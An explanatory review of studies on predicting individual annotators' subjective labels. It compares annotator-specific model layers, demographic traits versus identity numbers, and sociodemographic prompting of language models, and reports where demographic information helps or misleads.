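Dehghani's own group moved from modeling people by their demographic traits to modeling them by the labels they give. *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024), which Dehghani co-wrote, cites the 2019 paper among the evidence that people's backgrounds shape their labels. Its model nevertheless contains no demographic information. It learns a separate representation of each person from examples of that person's judgments.

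The team had 24 annotators read the same 2,000 Reddit posts and decide whether each had moral content. The annotators often disagreed. For example, four of six said a British expatriate's praise for a "brilliant unifying speech" had moral content. This labelling took 48,000 judgments, and the team aimed to model all 24 annotators with far fewer.

A small group of annotators first labels every post, and the researchers train a model with a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. Each remaining annotator then labels only 16 to 128 posts, and the researchers continue training the model on those labels. Since the model has already learned what most annotators have in common, it only needs examples of how the new annotator differs.

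The team measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts the model labeled moral that the annotator also labeled moral. Recall is the share of posts the annotator labeled moral that the model also labeled moral.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model with 80 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 of about 69 per cent. With six people in the first stage, or 25 per cent of the labelling budget, the best model's F1 was about 2 per cent higher than that of a standard model trained on everybody's labels. The 25 per cent leaves out the newcomers' own labels, which Golazizian and colleagues treat as negligible. Including 128 labels for each of the 18 newcomers brings the total to about 30 per cent, which is still a large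 saving.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) gives a better idea of what a model can learn about a person. The researchers used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for the five moral foundations, and added an "annotator layer" to BERT, an older Transformer model. In its simplest form, the layer models each annotator's tendency to use some labels more than others, whatever the tweet. This raised the average F1 from 62.6 to 66.8. A fuller version, which models how each annotator responds to features of the text, reached 72.8.

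Like the 2019 regression, the simple version cannot capture different readings of a particular text. More than half of the improvement in Ren and colleagues' experiment came from removing that limitation. However, they tested the model on new tweets labelled by the same 23 people, who had each labelled more than 5,000 tweets on average. Neither study helps with readers who have never labelled anything, the case where traits ought to be most useful.

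### Traits and identity numbers

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested traits on such readers. They combined five datasets in which Americans rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data contain 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators and record each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

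The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, by continuing its training on these labels. One version received only the text. Others also received a short description of the annotator's traits, the annotator's ID number, or both. The number is arbitrary, but during training the model can learn which ratings tend to go with it.

On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, traits improved the predictions in all five tasks. Identity numbers improved them much more, and adding traits to the numbers made no substantial difference. Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the models on annotators who were absent from the training data. The identity numbers were useless there, as expected, but the traits added almost nothing either. If the models had learned how older women, for example, tend to rate politeness, their predictions for a new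 older woman should have improved.

The explanation is that a rare combination of traits can identify a single person. Suppose the training data includes only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, and he finds most emails rude. Every rating paired with that description is his, so the model learns to predict "rude" for it. That prediction reflects only his ratings, and another man with the same description may find most emails polite.

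To check this, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique with annotators who shared a common one. Traits helped most with the unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for the common ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the model was using traits to recognise people, but it may not hold for every dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023), in which Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while identity numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

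### Asking a language model to judge as someone else

Fine-tuning requires many labels. Sociodemographic prompting avoids this requirement by describing a person's traits in a language model's prompt and asking the model to judge as that person would. Researchers sometimes use this method to simulate groups they have not recruited.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the technique on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness ratings from Orlikowski's collection and compared each model's predictions with the full spread of a group's ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. For one Reddit comment, four men and four women each gave an average offensiveness rating of 2.5 out of 5, but the women's ratings (1, 1, 3 and 5) varied more than the men's (2, 2, 3 and 3).

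A model's prediction consists of the probabilities it assigns to the five possible ratings. The researchers compared these with the group's ratings using the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If p is the model's distribution and q is the group's, the distance is

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right|$$

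They convert this into a similarity score, 1 − EMD/4, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the distributions are at opposite ends of the scale. For the comment above, the largest Llama model scored about 0.76 against the four men with no profile in its prompt, and 0.91 when the prompt asked it to answer as a man.

Without a profile, nearly all the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators, and the models were closest to people with a college degree. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The gap for base models is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

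Adding a profile helped base models with every group. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles moved these models closer to the real ratings given by White people and men, and further from those given by Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were greatest for offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087.

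The profiles seem mostly to have made the models answer as if the person were more easily offended, whatever the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings were 0.003 above the overall average, but instruction-tuned models raised their ratings by 0.039 when asked to answer as a woman. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive by 0.052, but the models raised their ratings by 0.080. The models' initial politeness ratings were too low, so a similar increase often brought them closer to the annotators' ratings. This happened even for Asian annotators, whose own politeness ratings were slightly below average.

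This comparison uses few human ratings per text, about six on average, so a group's "distribution" for one text may be a single person's answer. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with samples of equal density and with a simpler measure, whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

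A longer profile does not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five models and five tasks. When traits helped at all, one to three usually worked best, and the full profile tended to reduce agreement with people, with exceptions such as one model that did best on sentiment with five traits. On toxicity, Mistral's agreement with annotators rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. Some of the full profile's disadvantage is probably luck, because a single prompt is being compared with the best of many smaller combinations.

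Dehghani had already warned against using language models as stand-ins for diverse human participants. In *Perils and Opportunities in Using Large Language Models in Psychological Research* (2024), he, Suhaib Abdurahman, Mohammad Atari and others use the term "GPTology" for research that relies on these models without enough attention to their limits. They accept that the models can be useful for tasks such as labelling text, but they stress how much human psychology varies around the world and argue that psychologists should recruit more varied people instead of relying on a model's answers. The results for Black and Asian annotators support this advice, because the simulation was least reliable for these groups, which researchers might be most tempted to simulate.

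### Gains from newer demographic models

Other researchers still report gains from demographic traits in 2026, usually with models designed to use them. In *Learning Perspectivist Social Meaning via Demographic-Conditioned Fusion Embeddings*, Cercas Curry, La Cava and colleagues (2026) used labels from 543 people in the United States and Britain, who had marked whether social media comments expressed things like power, trust or support. Their model combines an embedding of the text with one of the annotator's gender, age and nationality, much as the 2019 model did. Adding the traits raised its score from 0.389 to 0.414 on a measure suited to rare labels, where the maximum is 1. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the profiles among annotators.

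However, they split the data by text, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. Most of the improvement was also in one age group. The score for annotators aged 18 to 24 rose by about 22 points out of 100, while no other age group gained much more than one point. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that this is because young people's readings differ most from the model's default. The model may instead have learned the habits of a few unusual annotators, since some combinations of traits were very rare. Shuffling the profiles cannot rule this out, because it breaks their link to individual annotators as well as to demographic groups. The researchers advise against using the model to make predictions about any particular person.

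*Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) presents DiADEM, a network that learns how much weight to give each trait. The paper reports that DiADEM clearly outperformed prompted language models and other neural networks on chatbot safety and political offence. On chatbot safety, its predicted disagreement for each conversation correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement. This is useful for finding divisive texts, but a model can predict that a text will divide people without being able to predict which side a new reader will take.

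Cai and Zafarani (2026) ran a stricter test in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* They used a hate speech dataset with 11,143 annotators, and neither the comments nor the people in the test set had appeared in the training data. Adding demographic traits raised their trained models' AUC by at most 0.6 points. AUC is the percentage of the time that a model ranks a hateful comment above a harmless one. On the offensiveness ratings that Orlikowski also used, where only the comments were new, the gain reached 7.5 points. Familiar annotators may explain part of this difference, but the second dataset was also much smaller, and its creators had deliberately included comments that divide people.

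Cai and Zafarani also split the hate speech data in 1,400 random ways, again with new people in every test set. Traits helped most when annotators in the training set largely agreed and those in the test set did not. Clear training labels probably make it easier to learn how groups differ, and that knowledge is useful only for texts that people disagree about. Traits can therefore help a little with unfamiliar people, but only under favourable conditions.

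### Why the 2019 gains can still hold

In 2019, adding traits improved predictions for all five moral foundations. The later results do not show that this finding was mistaken. One reason is that the 2019 regression had only a dozen or so weights for the traits of 950 people, so it could hardly have used those traits to identify individuals.

The studies also used different traits. Orlikowski's data covered age, gender, race and education, while Garten and colleagues used age, gender, political ideology and religiosity. Ideology and religiosity are much closer to a person's moral views. In the experiments by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, the best prompts for toxicity often included political affiliation or the importance of religion. The politeness and offensiveness data included neither, and most models did worse on those tasks when given traits. But the sentiment data included political identity,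 and traits still helped little, so the task must matter too. People's politics probably predict how they judge disrespect for authority better than whether they find a tweet cheerful.

The studies also measured success differently. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another find a joke offensive. The best guess for any individual in either group is "offensive", so group membership doesn't help a model that must choose a label. It does help a model that predicts averages, because the groups differ by ten percentage points. Orlikowski and colleagues scored exact labels, while the 2019 studies used R², which improves even when a prediction moves only slightly closer to someone's rating.

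Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, express this by dividing a person's judgment y into three parts:

$$y = c(\text{text}) + \delta(\text{text}, \text{traits}) + \varepsilon$$

Here c is how people in general see the text, δ is the shift associated with the person's traits, and ε is everything else about the person. If the ε terms are independent, averaging them over n people divides their variance by n. Averaging over people who share the same traits does not shrink δ, so δ is easier to detect in a group's average than in one person's answer.

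In their tests with prompted language models, adding traits and some reasoning about them barely changed accuracy for individuals, which was 0.588 with the additions and 0.587 without. The squared error in predicting the average of all annotators fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that improvement may be an artefact. A model that receives only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so its average answer tends towards yes or no, while varying the traits produces averages in between.

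The labels themselves provide better evidence. Across three datasets, Wang and colleagues found that no single trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two annotators from the same group were at most about three percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups. In 2019, four traits together added between 2 and 10 percentage points to the variation explained. The two sets of figures are similar in size, though not strictly comparable. Both are consistent with a real demographic effect that is much smaller than the differences between individuals.

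Measuring people's values directly may work better. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media comments and complete a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Moral values had far more influence on what people found offensive than their region of the world did, and concerns about care and purity mattered most. A person's own values also mattered more than the typical values of their country. Because the comparison is with geography, it does not show that values would outweigh political ideology or religiosity by as much.

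Asking people these questions directly would avoid the errors of the 2019 network, which had to estimate the answers from traits. It would take longer than recording four traits, but it would also work for readers who have not labelled any texts.
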